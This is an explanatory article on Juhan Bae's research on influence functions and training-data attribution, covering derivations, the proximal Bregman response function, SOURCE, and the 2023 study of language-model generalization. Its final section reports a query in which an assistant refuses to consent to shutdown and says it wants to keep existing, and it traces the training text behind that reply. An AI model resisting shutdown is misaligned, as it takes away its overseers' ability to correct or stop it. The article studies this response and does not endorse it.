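# Juhan Bae's work on influence functions and how language models generalize

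## Who is Juhan Bae, and what is an influence function?

Juhan Bae is a machine-learning researcher who works on training-data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour of a trained model. Most of that work concerns influence functions, which are formulas that estimate how a model would change if one training example carried slightly more or less weight. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) examined what these formulas measure in neural networks. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied them to language models of up to 52 billion parameters. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced SOURCE, a method that takes the course of training into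 account.

Bae's papers from 2018 to 2024 list his affiliation as the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, an AI research institute. His most frequent co-author is Roger Grosse. According to his university page, Grosse is an associate professor at Toronto and a founding member of the Vector Institute. He also works on training-data attribution as a member of the alignment team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The 2023 language-model study is an Anthropic paper, and its title page lists Bae, Grosse and Cem Anil as equal core contributors. The dblp bibliography page *Juhan Bae* lists further joint papers on attribution up to September 2025, including work on image-generating diffusion models and on making language models less toxic. Bae's GitHub profile features code from several of these projects, including Kronfluence, a package for computing influence functions.

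### Leave-one-out retraining

Training-data attribution scores each training example by how much it contributed to a particular model output, called the query, such as a language model's false statement or a classifier's wrong label for a photograph. The most direct way to get the score is leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting one example, retraining the model on the rest, and measuring the change in the query's loss. Loss is the quantity that training reduces, and it is higher when the model predicts worse. If the query's loss rises after an example is deleted, that example was helping to lower it.

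Removing each example in turn and retraining would take a million further training runs for a training set of a million examples. Two runs of a neural network on identical data also end with different parameters, because the starting point and the order of the examples are random. This noise can hide the effect of removing one example. Bae and colleagues therefore define the behaviour to be explained as an average over the randomness of training, which would multiply the number of runs again.

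### Deriving the influence function

Statisticians had long studied the same problem in much smaller models. The influence function comes from robust statistics, the study of how far a few odd observations can move an estimate, and is usually credited to Frank Hampel's 1974 work. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it into modern machine learning. The method calculates how fast the trained parameters change when a training example's weight changes by a tiny amount, then extrapolates to estimate the effect of deleting the example.

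Write $z_1, \dots, z_N$ for the training examples, $\theta$ for the parameters and $L(z, \theta)$ for the loss on one example. Training looks for the parameters $\theta^\star$ that minimise the average loss:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i, \theta)$$

Now give one example, $z_m$, an extra weight $\epsilon$, so that the quantity to minimise becomes $J(\theta) + \epsilon L(z_m, \theta)$. At $\epsilon = 0$ nothing has changed. At $\epsilon = -1/N$ the extra term cancels the example's own term in the average, which amounts to deleting it. The best parameters shift as $\epsilon$ varies, so call them $\theta^\star(\epsilon)$. At a minimum the gradient is zero:

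$$\nabla J(\theta^\star(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\, \nabla L(z_m, \theta^\star(\epsilon)) = 0$$

Differentiate this equation with respect to $\epsilon$ and set $\epsilon$ to zero. The first term gives the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$, multiplied by the speed at which the parameters move. The second term leaves the gradient of the example's loss. Solving for the speed gives the influence function:

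$$\frac{d\theta^\star}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_m, \theta^\star)$$

Multiplying by $-1/N$ gives the estimated effect of deletion on the parameters. A list of millions of small parameter shifts is hard to interpret, so the last step converts it into a change in the query's loss $f$ by the chain rule:

$$\text{change in } f \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\, \nabla f(\theta^\star)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_m, \theta^\star)$$

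This is the dot product between the query's gradient and the example's gradient rescaled by the inverse Hessian. A positive value means deleting the example would make the model worse on the query.

The rescaling matters because a single training example can move the parameters a long way where the loss is nearly flat, but hardly at all where it curves steeply, since there the other examples keep the parameters from moving much. Koh and Liang illustrate this with a simple classifier (logistic regression) trained to tell handwritten 1s from handwritten 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so without the inverse Hessian every training image of a 7 looks helpful for recognising a test image of a 7, and every 1 looks harmful. The full formula shows that many of the 7s are harmful, because they are drawn so differently from the test image that training on them makes the model less confident that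 the test image is a 7.

### A worked example

The mean of 2, 4, 6 and 8 is a simple model on which to try the formula. If the loss on each number $x$ is half the squared error, $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$, the average loss is lowest when $\theta$ is the mean, 5. The second derivative of each loss is 1, so $H = 1$. At $\theta = 5$, the gradient for the number 8 is $5 - 8 = -3$. The influence function therefore predicts that deleting the 8 will move the estimate by $\tfrac{1}{4} \times (-3) = -0.75$, to 4.25, while the true mean of the remaining numbers is 4.

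The prediction falls short because it follows a straight line where the real path bends. With extra weight $\epsilon$ on the 8, the exact minimiser is

$$\theta^\star(\epsilon) = \frac{5 + 8\epsilon}{1 + \epsilon}$$

and the influence function replaces this curve by its tangent at zero, $5 + 3\epsilon$. At $\epsilon = -1/4$ the curve has reached 4 and the tangent only 4.25. Put another way, deleting the 8 also deletes its share of the curvature. The three remaining terms hold the estimate in place with only three quarters of the original strength, while the formula still uses the full Hessian.

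Deleting one data point corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/N$, so a larger dataset means a smaller step, and a curve stays close to its tangent over a short step. For a mean, the true shift is the gradient divided by $N - 1$ and the predicted shift is the gradient divided by $N$. The prediction is therefore 75% of the true change with four numbers and 99.9% with a thousand.

Koh and Liang also tested the formula on a more realistic problem. They trained a logistic regression on 55,000 images of the ten handwritten digits, picked a test image that the model got wrong, and took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on it. They then retrained the model 500 times, leaving out a different one of these images each time. The predicted and actual changes in loss again matched closely. But logistic regression suits the formula, because the derivation assumes that the loss has a single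 minimum and that training has reached it. Neural networks generally satisfy neither condition.

### Why the Hessian of a large network needs an approximation

A network with $D$ parameters has a Hessian with $D$ rows and $D$ columns. With 52 billion parameters, the matrix has about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries, far too many to store, and the computation needed to invert it grows with the cube of $D$. Koh and Liang avoided forming the matrix. Multiplying the Hessian by a vector takes about as much computation as a gradient, and an iterative solver can use many such products to approximate the inverse Hessian times the query's gradient. One dot product per training example then gives all the scores for that query. But the solver often needs thousands of steps, and the whole process starts again for each new query.

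The Hessian is hard to invert because of its size, and it may not have an inverse. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse divides the gradient's component along each of a set of perpendicular directions by the curvature in that direction. These curvatures are the Hessian's eigenvalues. A network with more parameters than training examples usually has directions in which the loss does not change, so the curvature there is zero and the division is undefined. If training stopped before reaching a minimum, as it normally does, some curvatures may also be negative.

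Researchers usually make two changes to the Hessian before inverting it. First they replace it with the Gauss-Newton Hessian $G$, which treats the network's outputs as a linear function of its parameters near their current values and keeps only the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. For the usual loss functions, $G$ has no negative eigenvalues. Then they add a small positive number $\lambda$, called the damping, to every eigenvalue and invert $G + \lambda I$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the inverse scales a direction of zero curvature by 100 instead of infinity, while the factor for a curvature of 10 only drops from 0.1 to 0.0999. Damping also changes the estimate, because a larger $\lambda$ keeps the estimated parameters closer to the current ones.

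The remaining problem is the size of the matrix. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the inverse with statistics of the loss landscape. Bae's work mostly keeps the inverse and approximates the matrix with a technique borrowed from optimization.

The technique is K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). Martens and Grosse designed it to speed up training and described it in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (2015). The form used for influence functions ignores all interactions between layers, which leaves one block of the matrix for each layer. Within a layer, the gradient for the weight that joins input $i$ to output $j$ is $a_i s_j$, the input's value times the gradient at the output. (K-FAC computes these gradients on outputs sampled from the model's own predictions,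 not on the training labels.) Each entry of the block is the average of the product of two such gradients, $a_i s_j a_k s_l$. K-FAC replaces this average with the average of $a_i a_k$ times the average of $s_j s_l$. The block can then be built from two small matrices, $A$ for the inputs and $S$ for the output gradients. It is their Kronecker product, formed by multiplying each entry of $A$ by the whole of $S$, and its inverse is the Kronecker product of the two small inverses.

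The replacement would be exact if the inputs were independent of the gradients, but in real networks they are not. Martens and Grosse call it a major approximation and doubt that any realistic assumptions would make it exact. They computed the exact matrix for a small digit classifier and found that K-FAC reproduced its coarse structure.

George, Laurent and colleagues introduced EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version of K-FAC, in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (2018). EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions but re-estimates the curvature along them. In K-FAC, every eigenvalue must be the product of one eigenvalue of $A$ and one of $S$, whereas EK-FAC sets each eigenvalue separately to the average squared gradient along its direction. George and colleagues proved that the resulting matrix is at least as close to the true block as K-FAC's, measured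 by the squared differences between entries. They also warn that a closer matrix does not guarantee a closer result when its inverse multiplies a gradient. Influence functions require that product, so the proof does not establish how accurate their estimates are.

EK-FAC needs far less memory than the full curvature block. A layer with 1,000 inputs, 4,000 outputs and no bias terms has 4 million weights, so its full curvature block has $(4 \times 10^6)^2 = 1.6 \times 10^{13}$ entries. At four bytes each, they would fill 64 terabytes. EK-FAC needs 1 million entries for $A$, 16 million for $S$ and 4 million for the corrected eigenvalues, which add up to 21 million entries, or 84 megabytes. Damping takes almost no extra computation, since it only adds $\lambda$ to the 4 million stored eigenvalues, and one decomposition of $A$ and $S$ can be reused for every later query.

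### Bae's earlier work on optimization

Within months of EK-FAC's publication, Bae was using it for a different purpose, to train networks that represent uncertainty about their own weights. The training method, *noisy natural gradient*, adds random noise to the weights during training, shaped by the inverse of the damped curvature matrix. The original version, from *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017), used K-FAC to approximate that matrix. In *Eigenvalue Corrected Noisy Natural Gradient*, Bae, Zhang and Grosse (2018) replaced K-FAC with EK-FAC and reported better results on regression and classification tasks.

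Two years later Bae and Grosse (2020), in *Δ-STN*, took up the tuning of hyperparameters, settings such as the strength of weight decay that ordinary training leaves fixed. To adjust a hyperparameter $h$ by gradient descent, one needs to know how the best weights $w$ respond when $h$ changes. For a training loss $L_T$, that response is

$$-\left(\frac{\partial^2 L_T}{\partial w^2}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 L_T}{\partial w\, \partial h}$$

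If $h$ is the weight $\epsilon$ of a single training example, the second factor is that example's gradient and the whole expression is the influence function. Bae and Grosse trained an auxiliary model, a hypernetwork, to approximate the response instead of computing the inverse.

The closest forerunner is *Amortized Proximal Optimization* (Bae, Vicol and colleagues, March 2022), which presented a method for choosing learning rates and other parts of an update rule. The method scores each training step by the loss on the current batch plus two penalties, one on changes in the network's predictions for other data and one on the distance the weights move. With a linear approximation to the loss and a quadratic one to the prediction penalty, the best step is the gradient multiplied by $(\lambda_{\text{FSD}}\, G + \lambda_{\text{WSD}}\, I)^{-1}$, where $\lambda_{\text{FSD}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{WSD}}$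 set the strengths of the prediction and weight penalties. For common choices of the prediction penalty, this matrix is the inverse of a damped Gauss-Newton Hessian, with the weight penalty supplying the damping.

A one-dimensional regression example in the paper shows why the method uses both penalties. With only the weight penalty, fitting one new point shifts the whole curve and overwrites the other predictions. With only the prediction penalty, the curve spikes narrowly at the new point, and nearby predictions don't improve. Using both produces a local adjustment that also improves nearby predictions. Six months later, Bae used the same two penalties to define the proximal Bregman response function, his account of what influence functions approximate in a neural network.

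## What do influence functions measure in a neural network?

Influence functions predict the results of leave-one-out retraining well for logistic regression. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), Samyadeep Basu, Phil Pope and Soheil Feizi compared influence estimates with retraining results in neural networks and found that they often disagree. They reported that the estimates' accuracy varied with the network's width and depth, the strength of weight decay, the choice of test example and the method for approximating the inverse Hessian.

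Because of this mismatch, many researchers judge influence functions by indirect tests, such as whether high scores pick out training examples with deliberately corrupted labels. Such tests are little help in finding out whether a more accurate solver would improve the estimates. Bae and colleagues therefore looked for the quantity that the formula does approximate in a neural network, so that researchers could measure the formula's accuracy directly.

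### Five sources of mismatch

In 2022, Bae and his coauthors started from retraining a network without a training example and changed one thing at a time until they reached the influence function. They measured how much each change shifted the network's outputs on the training data.

The first difference between influence functions and retraining from scratch is the starting point. Retraining from scratch without an example, called a cold start, begins from the original random parameters. The influence function describes small changes around the trained parameters, so it is closer to a warm start, where training continues from those parameters without the example. Logistic regression with weight decay has a single minimum, so both methods reach the same parameters. A network with more parameters than training examples has many minima, and the one that gradient descent reaches depends on where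 it began. The resulting difference between the cold-start and warm-start parameters is called the warm-start gap.

Damping acts as a penalty on the squared distance from the trained parameters, so a damped influence function approximates a warm start that stays close to the trained model. The proximity gap is the difference this penalty makes.

The non-convergence gap arises because most training runs stop before they reach a minimum. If training then resumes without one example, much of the change may come from the extra training. Suppose that in the earlier task of estimating the mean of 2, 4, 6 and 8, training stopped early at an estimate of 3. Resuming without the 8 raises the estimate to 4, although deleting the largest number should lower it. Resuming with all four numbers would have raised it to 5, so the deletion lowered the result by 1 while the extra training raised it by 2.

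The two remaining sources are linearization error, which comes from following a tangent instead of the true curve, and solver error, which comes from approximating the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient.

Bae and colleagues use the word "error" only for linearization and the solver. The warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps would remain even if every computation were exact, because retraining and influence functions answer different questions. Retraining shows how a model would have turned out if it had never trained on an example, while influence functions estimate how the existing model would shift if the example lost its weight and little else changed. For the non-convergence gap, they consider influence functions arguably more useful than retraining, since anyone studying an example would not want its effect mixed with that of longer training.

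The three gaps were much larger than the two errors in most of the networks they tested. In a two-layer transformer trained on news text, the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps were about 58, 31 and 62, while the linearization error was 5.0 and the solver error was 3.3. In a multilayer perceptron (a plain network of fully connected layers) trained on the MNIST handwritten digits, the warm-start and non-convergence gaps were each about 0.21, the proximity gap was 0.006, and neither error exceeded 0.001. For logistic regression, all five were zero to three decimal places.

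Stronger weight decay reduced all five differences, which agrees with Basu and colleagues' finding that it brings influence estimates closer to the results of retraining. More damping reduced the linearization and solver errors but widened the proximity gap. Deleting a larger share of the data sharply increased the linearization error. However, Bae and colleagues did not find the strong dependence on network depth that Basu and colleagues had reported.

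### The proximal Bregman response function

The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) is the set of parameters that answers the second question, about adjusting the existing model. Write $\theta^s$ for the parameters at the end of training and $y_i(\theta)$ for the network's output on training example $i$. The PBRF minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i\big(y_i(\theta),\, y_i(\theta^s)\big) \;+\; \epsilon\, L(z_m, \theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert \theta - \theta^s \rVert^2$$

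where $\epsilon = -1/N$ again corresponds to deleting $z_m$.

The sum on the left penalises changes to the model's predictions. $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, the gap between a function and its tangent. If $\ell_i(y)$ is the loss on example $i$ when the output is $y$, then

$$D_i(y, y^s) = \ell_i(y) - \ell_i(y^s) - \nabla \ell_i(y^s)^\top (y - y^s)$$

For half the squared error, the divergence is $\tfrac{1}{2}(y - y^s)^2$, which depends on the distance from the current prediction and not on the training label. The divergence is never negative and is zero at $\theta^s$, so the trained parameters are optimal when $\epsilon = 0$, even if training stopped early.

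The middle term has a negative weight, so it pushes up the loss on the deleted example. The last term is the proximity penalty that damping introduces.

In the example of the mean, with training stopped at 3 and no damping, the PBRF is 1.33 and the influence function gives 1.75. Both are below 3, as they should be after deleting the 8, the largest number. But both fall by more than 1, which is the effect of deleting the 8 when training runs to the end. The PBRF removes the effect of extra training but does not match the result of full retraining.

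For each model, Bae and colleagues picked 20 training examples at random and deleted them one at a time. They compared the influence function's predicted changes in test loss with the changes under retraining from scratch, continued training and the PBRF. The table gives their MNIST results. Each cell shows the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the values follow a straight line, followed by the rank correlation, which depends only on their order. The last four networks are convolutional image classifiers.

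| Network | PBRF | Continued training | Retraining from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.22 / 0.35 | −0.55 / 0.01 |
| LeNet | 0.93 / 0.52 | 0.32 / 0.25 | −0.19 / 0.12 |
| AlexNet | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.58 | −0.16 / −0.08 |
| VGG13 | 0.98 / 0.77 | −0.28 / −0.51 | 0.45 / −0.07 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.02 / 0.09 | 0.09 / −0.06 |

The contrast between the first and last columns is large, but 20 deletions is a small sample. The multilayer perceptron's −0.55 probably reflects no relationship rather than a negative one, since the rank correlation is 0.01 and an appendix table gives a Pearson correlation of −0.10 for what appears to be the same comparison. LeNet's results also show that a high Pearson correlation can accompany a poor ordering. Its rank correlation with the PBRF is only 0.52, which matters to a user who wants a ranked list of training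 examples.

Influence functions also agree with the PBRF partly because of how the PBRF is defined. Its minimiser is exactly the damped influence function with the Gauss-Newton Hessian when the network's outputs and the deleted example's loss are replaced by linear approximations and the divergence by a quadratic one. The correlations therefore measure how much error linearization and the solver introduce. They cannot establish that the PBRF is what users want to know, and often it isn't. For example, someone who asks which documents gave a model a false belief usually wants to know whether the model would have formed the belief without them.

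Bae and colleagues reply that the usual applications do not depend on exact retraining. To support this, they gave random labels to 10% of the examples in a small MNIST training set and ranked every example by its estimated influence on its own loss. The top 20% of the PBRF's ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled examples, and influence functions were similarly effective. This is good evidence that both methods can find bad labels, but weaker evidence for claims about what a model would have learned from other data. In their 2024 paper on SOURCE, Bae and colleagues acknowledged that it is often unclear how such tasks relate to predicting the effects of retraining.

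### SOURCE and the return to retraining

In 2024 Bae and colleagues returned to the original question of how the trained model would differ without a given training example. Their method, SOURCE, approximates unrolled differentiation, which treats the whole training run as one calculation and differentiates its result with respect to the example's weight.

If the example appears in the batch at step $k$ of stochastic gradient descent, changing its weight slightly displaces the parameters along its gradient by an amount proportional to the learning rate $\eta$. Each later step multiplies this displacement by $I - \eta H$, where $H$ is the Hessian at that step. The example's effect on the final parameters is the sum of the resulting displacements at the end of training, one for each time the example appeared. The calculation does not assume that training converged or that the loss has a single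 minimum.

Exact unrolling is computationally demanding because it needs the parameters from every training step. Bae and colleagues did not know of anyone applying it exactly to a model with more than 300,000 parameters. SOURCE needs less computation because it divides training into segments and treats the average gradient and average curvature as constant within each one. It also treats the random variation at different steps as independent.

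In a direction with curvature $\sigma$, each step multiplies an existing displacement by $1 - \eta\sigma$. Over a segment of $K$ steps, the example's repeated contributions add up to a geometric series:

$$\eta \sum_{j=0}^{K-1} (1-\eta\sigma)^j = \frac{1-(1-\eta\sigma)^K}{\sigma} \approx \frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}$$

This factor replaces $1/\sigma$ in the undamped influence function. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, both are about 1 at a curvature of 1. At a curvature of 0.01, SOURCE's factor is about 9.5, while $1/\sigma$ is 100. The loss is so flat in that direction that 100 steps are too few for the parameters to reach the new minimum, so the example has had only part of its eventual effect.

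Damping has a similar effect. With $\lambda = 1/(\eta K)$, which is 0.1 here, an influence function gives 9.1 at a curvature of 0.01. A damped influence function is therefore roughly SOURCE with a single segment, and the learning rate and length of training determine the damping, which users otherwise tune by hand. Damping contributed to the mismatch with retraining in the 2022 account, but here the right amount helps describe a training run of limited length.

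With several segments, the later ones also alter whatever the earlier ones produced. For segment $\ell$, with average gradient $\bar g_\ell$ for the example, average Hessian $\bar H_\ell$, learning rate $\eta_\ell$ and $K_\ell$ steps, define

$$S_\ell = e^{-\eta_\ell K_\ell \bar H_\ell}, \qquad r_\ell = (I - S_\ell)\,\bar H_\ell^{-1}\,\bar g_\ell$$

The estimated effect of deletion on the final parameters is then

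$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} S_L S_{L-1}\cdots S_{\ell+1}\, r_\ell$$

After another segment of 100 steps at the same learning rate, about 90% of an earlier displacement would remain at a curvature of 0.01, but almost none at a curvature of 1. The formula thus accounts for forgetting during later training. It uses EK-FAC for the curvature and, as with ordinary influence functions, the dot product of the parameter change with the query's gradient gives the change in the model's behaviour.

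### How well SOURCE predicts retraining

Bae and colleagues evaluated SOURCE mainly with the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They drew 100 random subsets of the training data, each usually half the full set, and retrained the model on each subset between 5 and 100 times with different random seeds. For each subset, they added up the attribution scores of the examples it contained. The LDS is the rank correlation between these sums and the retrained models' average measured behaviour on a query, averaged over many queries.

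The models ranged from a digit classifier with 560,000 parameters to GPT-2, a language model with about 120 million. In most tests, SOURCE used six saved checkpoints grouped into three segments. On FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, SOURCE scored 0.46 with a single trained model, compared with 0.30 for EK-FAC influence functions and 0.20 for TracIn, which adds up gradient dot products across checkpoints without using curvature. Averaging the scores from ten models raised SOURCE to 0.53 and influence functions to 0.45, so even SOURCE's predicted order was far from exact.

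SOURCE also had the highest LDS on the other standard tasks, except on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, when the researchers averaged over ten models. They then tried a more direct test on CIFAR-10 and three other tasks. For each of 100 correctly classified test examples, they removed the training examples that a method ranked as most helpful, retrained the model, and checked whether it now misclassified the test example. Removing SOURCE's selections caused more mistakes than removing those of the other methods, including on CIFAR-10.

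Two settings violated the assumptions of ordinary influence functions more severely. In one, Bae and colleagues corrupted 30% of the training targets and stopped training after three passes through the data. SOURCE did best, and influence functions did worse than TracIn. In the other, training had two stages. One network first learned digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, then trained only on digits rotated by 30 degrees. The task was to trace its final behaviour on the 30-degree digits back to the first stage. SOURCE could treat the stages as separate segments, while influence functions had to pool the data as if the model had learned it all together. In both settings, SOURCE using one model usually beat the other methods using ten.

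Every method's score dropped sharply when only one example was left out of retraining. Bae and colleagues attribute the drop to the randomness of training. When they removed this randomness from linear models by solving for the exact minimum, influence functions remained accurate for single deletions, which supports their explanation.

SOURCE's computation is roughly that of EK-FAC influence functions multiplied by the number of checkpoints, so about six times as much in most of these tests. A faster version averages the parameters within each segment, so the multiplier is the number of segments instead, but it generally scored lower. Both versions need checkpoints and records of the training settings, which outside researchers may not have. Bae and colleagues also warn that gradients and curvature may change too quickly during the pretraining of large transformers to be approximated by a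 constant average within each segment. Using more segments would help but require more computation.

### Randomness, curvature and optimizers

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, give randomness a larger role in the explanation. They treat training as drawing one model from a distribution of possible models, and ask how removing data changes that distribution. On this view, a low correlation with leave-one-out retraining may mean only that the change is too small to detect in a few runs. In their 2022 experiments, Bae and colleagues reused the starting point and batch order when they retrained from scratch, but they ran each deletion only once. Some of the mismatch that they attributed to a difference between what influence functions and retraining measure may therefore have been noise.

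In the same work, Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the unrolled estimate approaches the influence function as training continues, except for a component in directions where the loss is completely flat. The conditions include a learning rate that shrinks over time and sufficiently fast convergence to a local minimum, which need not be unique. In a small regression network, the correlation between the two methods reached about 90% late in training. The proof gives a justification for influence functions that does not depend on the PBRF, but it applies only to long training, so SOURCE keeps its advantage on models that have not converged.

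A distribution can also change without its average moving much. In a one-dimensional regression, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training point whose removal shifted the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary far more between training runs. SOURCE estimates average effects and the LDS averages over runs, so neither would show that such a point matters.

The accuracy of the inverse Hessian also matters more than it seemed to in the 2022 experiments, where solver error was small. Those experiments used an iterative solver with thousands of steps, whereas SOURCE and later influence-function studies used EK-FAC, which is faster but approximate. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which Bae co-wrote, combines the two approaches in an algorithm called ASTRA. ASTRA starts from the EK-FAC answer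 and improves it with an iterative solver that uses EK-FAC to choose better steps. It usually converged in fewer than 200 steps.

ASTRA raised the LDS of both influence functions and SOURCE in almost all settings. The largest gain was on CIFAR-10, where the LDS of influence functions averaged over several models rose from 0.25 to 0.6. EK-FAC makes extra simplifying assumptions for convolutional layers, which may also explain SOURCE's weaker result on that dataset. Wang and colleagues traced much of the benefit to directions of low curvature, where an iterative solver converges last. Stopping the solver early acts as extra damping and suppresses those directions. Some of the apparent failure of influence functions in neural networks therefore came from numerical error.

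Unrolling also has errors. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, studied an efficient version of SGD-influence, an unrolling method that assumes plain stochastic gradient descent. Most modern models are instead trained with AdamW, an optimizer that keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales each parameter's step. Deng and colleagues removed an example from a single training step, replayed the rest of the run, and compared the result with the method's estimate. For GPT-2 at a learning rate of 0.00001, accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation between estimates and replayed results from 0.48 to 0.84.

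Deng and colleagues did not test SOURCE, which has a version for optimizers of this kind. That version treats the rescaling as fixed within each segment, whereas their method follows the optimizer's running averages from step to step. After they corrected for the optimizer, most of the remaining error came from the straight-line approximation. This error grew with the learning rate and the number of steps left in training. For a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the corrected method's correlation was 0.67 at the lowest learning rate they tried and 0.28 at the highest.

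Linearization was one of the smallest sources of mismatch in 2022, when the target was the PBRF, which keeps the model close to its current state. A real training run has no such constraint, and a small early change can grow over thousands of steps. SOURCE relies on the same linearization, so its accuracy on long runs at high learning rates needs separate testing.

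## How were influence functions applied to large language models, and what did they find?

Before 2023, the largest networks researchers had applied influence functions to were image models with about 300 million parameters. In August 2023, Grosse and 16 co-authors published influence estimates for four pretrained language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. They wanted to know whether a model's responses repeat passages from the training data or generalize from many of them.

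Their queries ranged from simple facts to computer code, arithmetic problems and conversations with an early Anthropic assistant. Each query has a prompt and a completion, and the aim is to explain the log-probability the model gives the completion after the prompt. A training example is a sequence of 512 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its influence is the estimated rise in that log-probability from adding one more copy to the training data. An influence of 1 would make the completion about 2.7 times as likely.

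### Searching the training data

Grosse and colleagues fitted EK-FAC, the compact approximation of the network's curvature, once for each model. For each query, they multiplied the gradient of the completion's log-probability by the inverse of the damped curvature matrix, then took the dot product of the result with each candidate training sequence's gradient. They set the damping in each layer to a tenth of the average eigenvalue.

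Grosse and colleagues had to adapt EK-FAC for language models. A transformer applies the same weights at every token, so the gradient of a sequence is a sum over its tokens. They built EK-FAC's two small matrices as if the tokens were independent, then computed the corrected eigenvalues from the full sums. They also used only the multilayer perceptron (MLP) weights, which process each token separately and make up most of a transformer's parameters. The results therefore omit any influence through the attention weights, which move information between tokens.

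With EK-FAC, transforming a query's gradient takes little compute, but the search still requires a gradient for every candidate sequence. Computing gradients for the whole pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining, and the simplest procedure would repeat that computation for every query.

Grosse and colleagues first tried to reduce the computation with TF-IDF filtering, a standard text-search method that scores each training sequence by the tokens it shares with the query, giving rare tokens more weight. They computed influence only for the 10,000 highest-scoring sequences. But this filter misses cases in which a model generalizes between texts with few words in common. In a talk about the study, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse said this bias had made the approach unworkable.

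The alternative, query batching, works because a training sequence's gradient does not depend on the query. One pass through the training data can serve many queries if all the transformed query gradients fit in memory. Each is about as large as the weights it covers, so Grosse and colleagues stored the gradient for each weight matrix as a rank-32 approximation, the product of two thin matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, this reduces 4 million numbers to 160,000. The approximation hardly changed the influence scores, and it let about 50 queries share each pass.

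The filtered results still helped Grosse and colleagues decide how much unfiltered text to search. They estimated that, for most queries, they would have to scan about 5 million sequences to find ten as influential as the ten best from TF-IDF. They scanned at least 10 million, or roughly 5 billion tokens. This was only a fraction of the pretraining corpus, so they probably missed some more influential sequences.

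### Checking the estimates

Grosse and colleagues compared their estimates with the PBRF, Bae's account of what influence functions approximate in a neural network, because retraining a large language model to check each score would have taken far too much computation. They made the comparison on small networks trained on regression and image datasets, and on the 810-million-parameter language model. They tested EK-FAC, LiSSA (the iterative solver that Koh and Liang had used), and a plain dot product of the two gradients, which ignores curvature.

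EK-FAC and LiSSA correlated about equally well with the PBRF, and both did better than the plain dot product on every task. EK-FAC took less than a tenth of the time LiSSA did, because LiSSA has to rerun its solver for each query. Using curvature also improved the search results. In one test, Grosse and colleagues ranked 100,000 sequences by their influence on a sentence about measuring inflation with the Consumer Price Index. With EK-FAC, 36 of the top 50 sequences contained keywords from the query, compared with 10 for the dot product.

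Agreement with the PBRF does not show that retraining would give the same result. The largest model in the comparison also had only 810 million parameters, and the researchers could only approximate its PBRF. Most of the study's striking examples come from the 52-billion-parameter model, for which they made no such comparison.

### How widely influence is spread

For most completions, influence was spread across many training passages. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Grosse and colleagues consider these percentages crude because they ignore negative influence, and suspect that influence is more concentrated than the percentages suggest.

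For the 52-billion-parameter model, Bae and his coauthors plotted the highest influence scores for eight queries. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and none exceeded 1. Learning a whole completion takes a much larger rise in log-probability than any one of these sequences provided, so many sequences must have contributed to each completion.

Influence scores could be much higher in smaller models, and some of the highest belonged to sequences that seemed irrelevant. For an arithmetic problem about babysitting pay, the top sequence in the 810-million-parameter model was about German politics and had an influence of 9.9. The scores of such sequences often came from just a few tokens. Grosse and colleagues generally left the most extreme of these sequences out of their examples, but they did not establish whether the scores were errors or real effects.

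They also checked that the method could detect copying. For six famous passages, including the opening of *Anna Karenina* and part of the Gettysburg Address, the top sequences contained the same words. For the assistant's ordinary responses, they found no copied sentences, even among the TF-IDF results, where copies would be easiest to find. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, a shorter account of the study, therefore concludes that model outputs do not seem to result from pure memorization. The models could still have memorized text in subtler ways that the search missed.

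### Model size and the shutdown query

In the study's main example, a user tells the assistant that an experiment is over and asks it to consent to being shut down. The assistant refuses, saying that it enjoys living and learning and would like to continue for as long as possible.

In the 810-million-parameter model, the top sequences share phrases with this reply but not its subject. One is about Anglican churches in colonial America, which had grown used to "existing under their own authority". Another is about an Israeli government that had lost its majority and so had "no right to continue existing".

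For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequence is an excerpt from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two* in which the ship's computer, Hal, tells the crew that it enjoys working with people and asks why they have to leave. The next sequence describes a man in a desert dying of thirst and too weak to run from a snake. It doesn't mention AI and shares few words with the query, so the likely link is the theme of survival.

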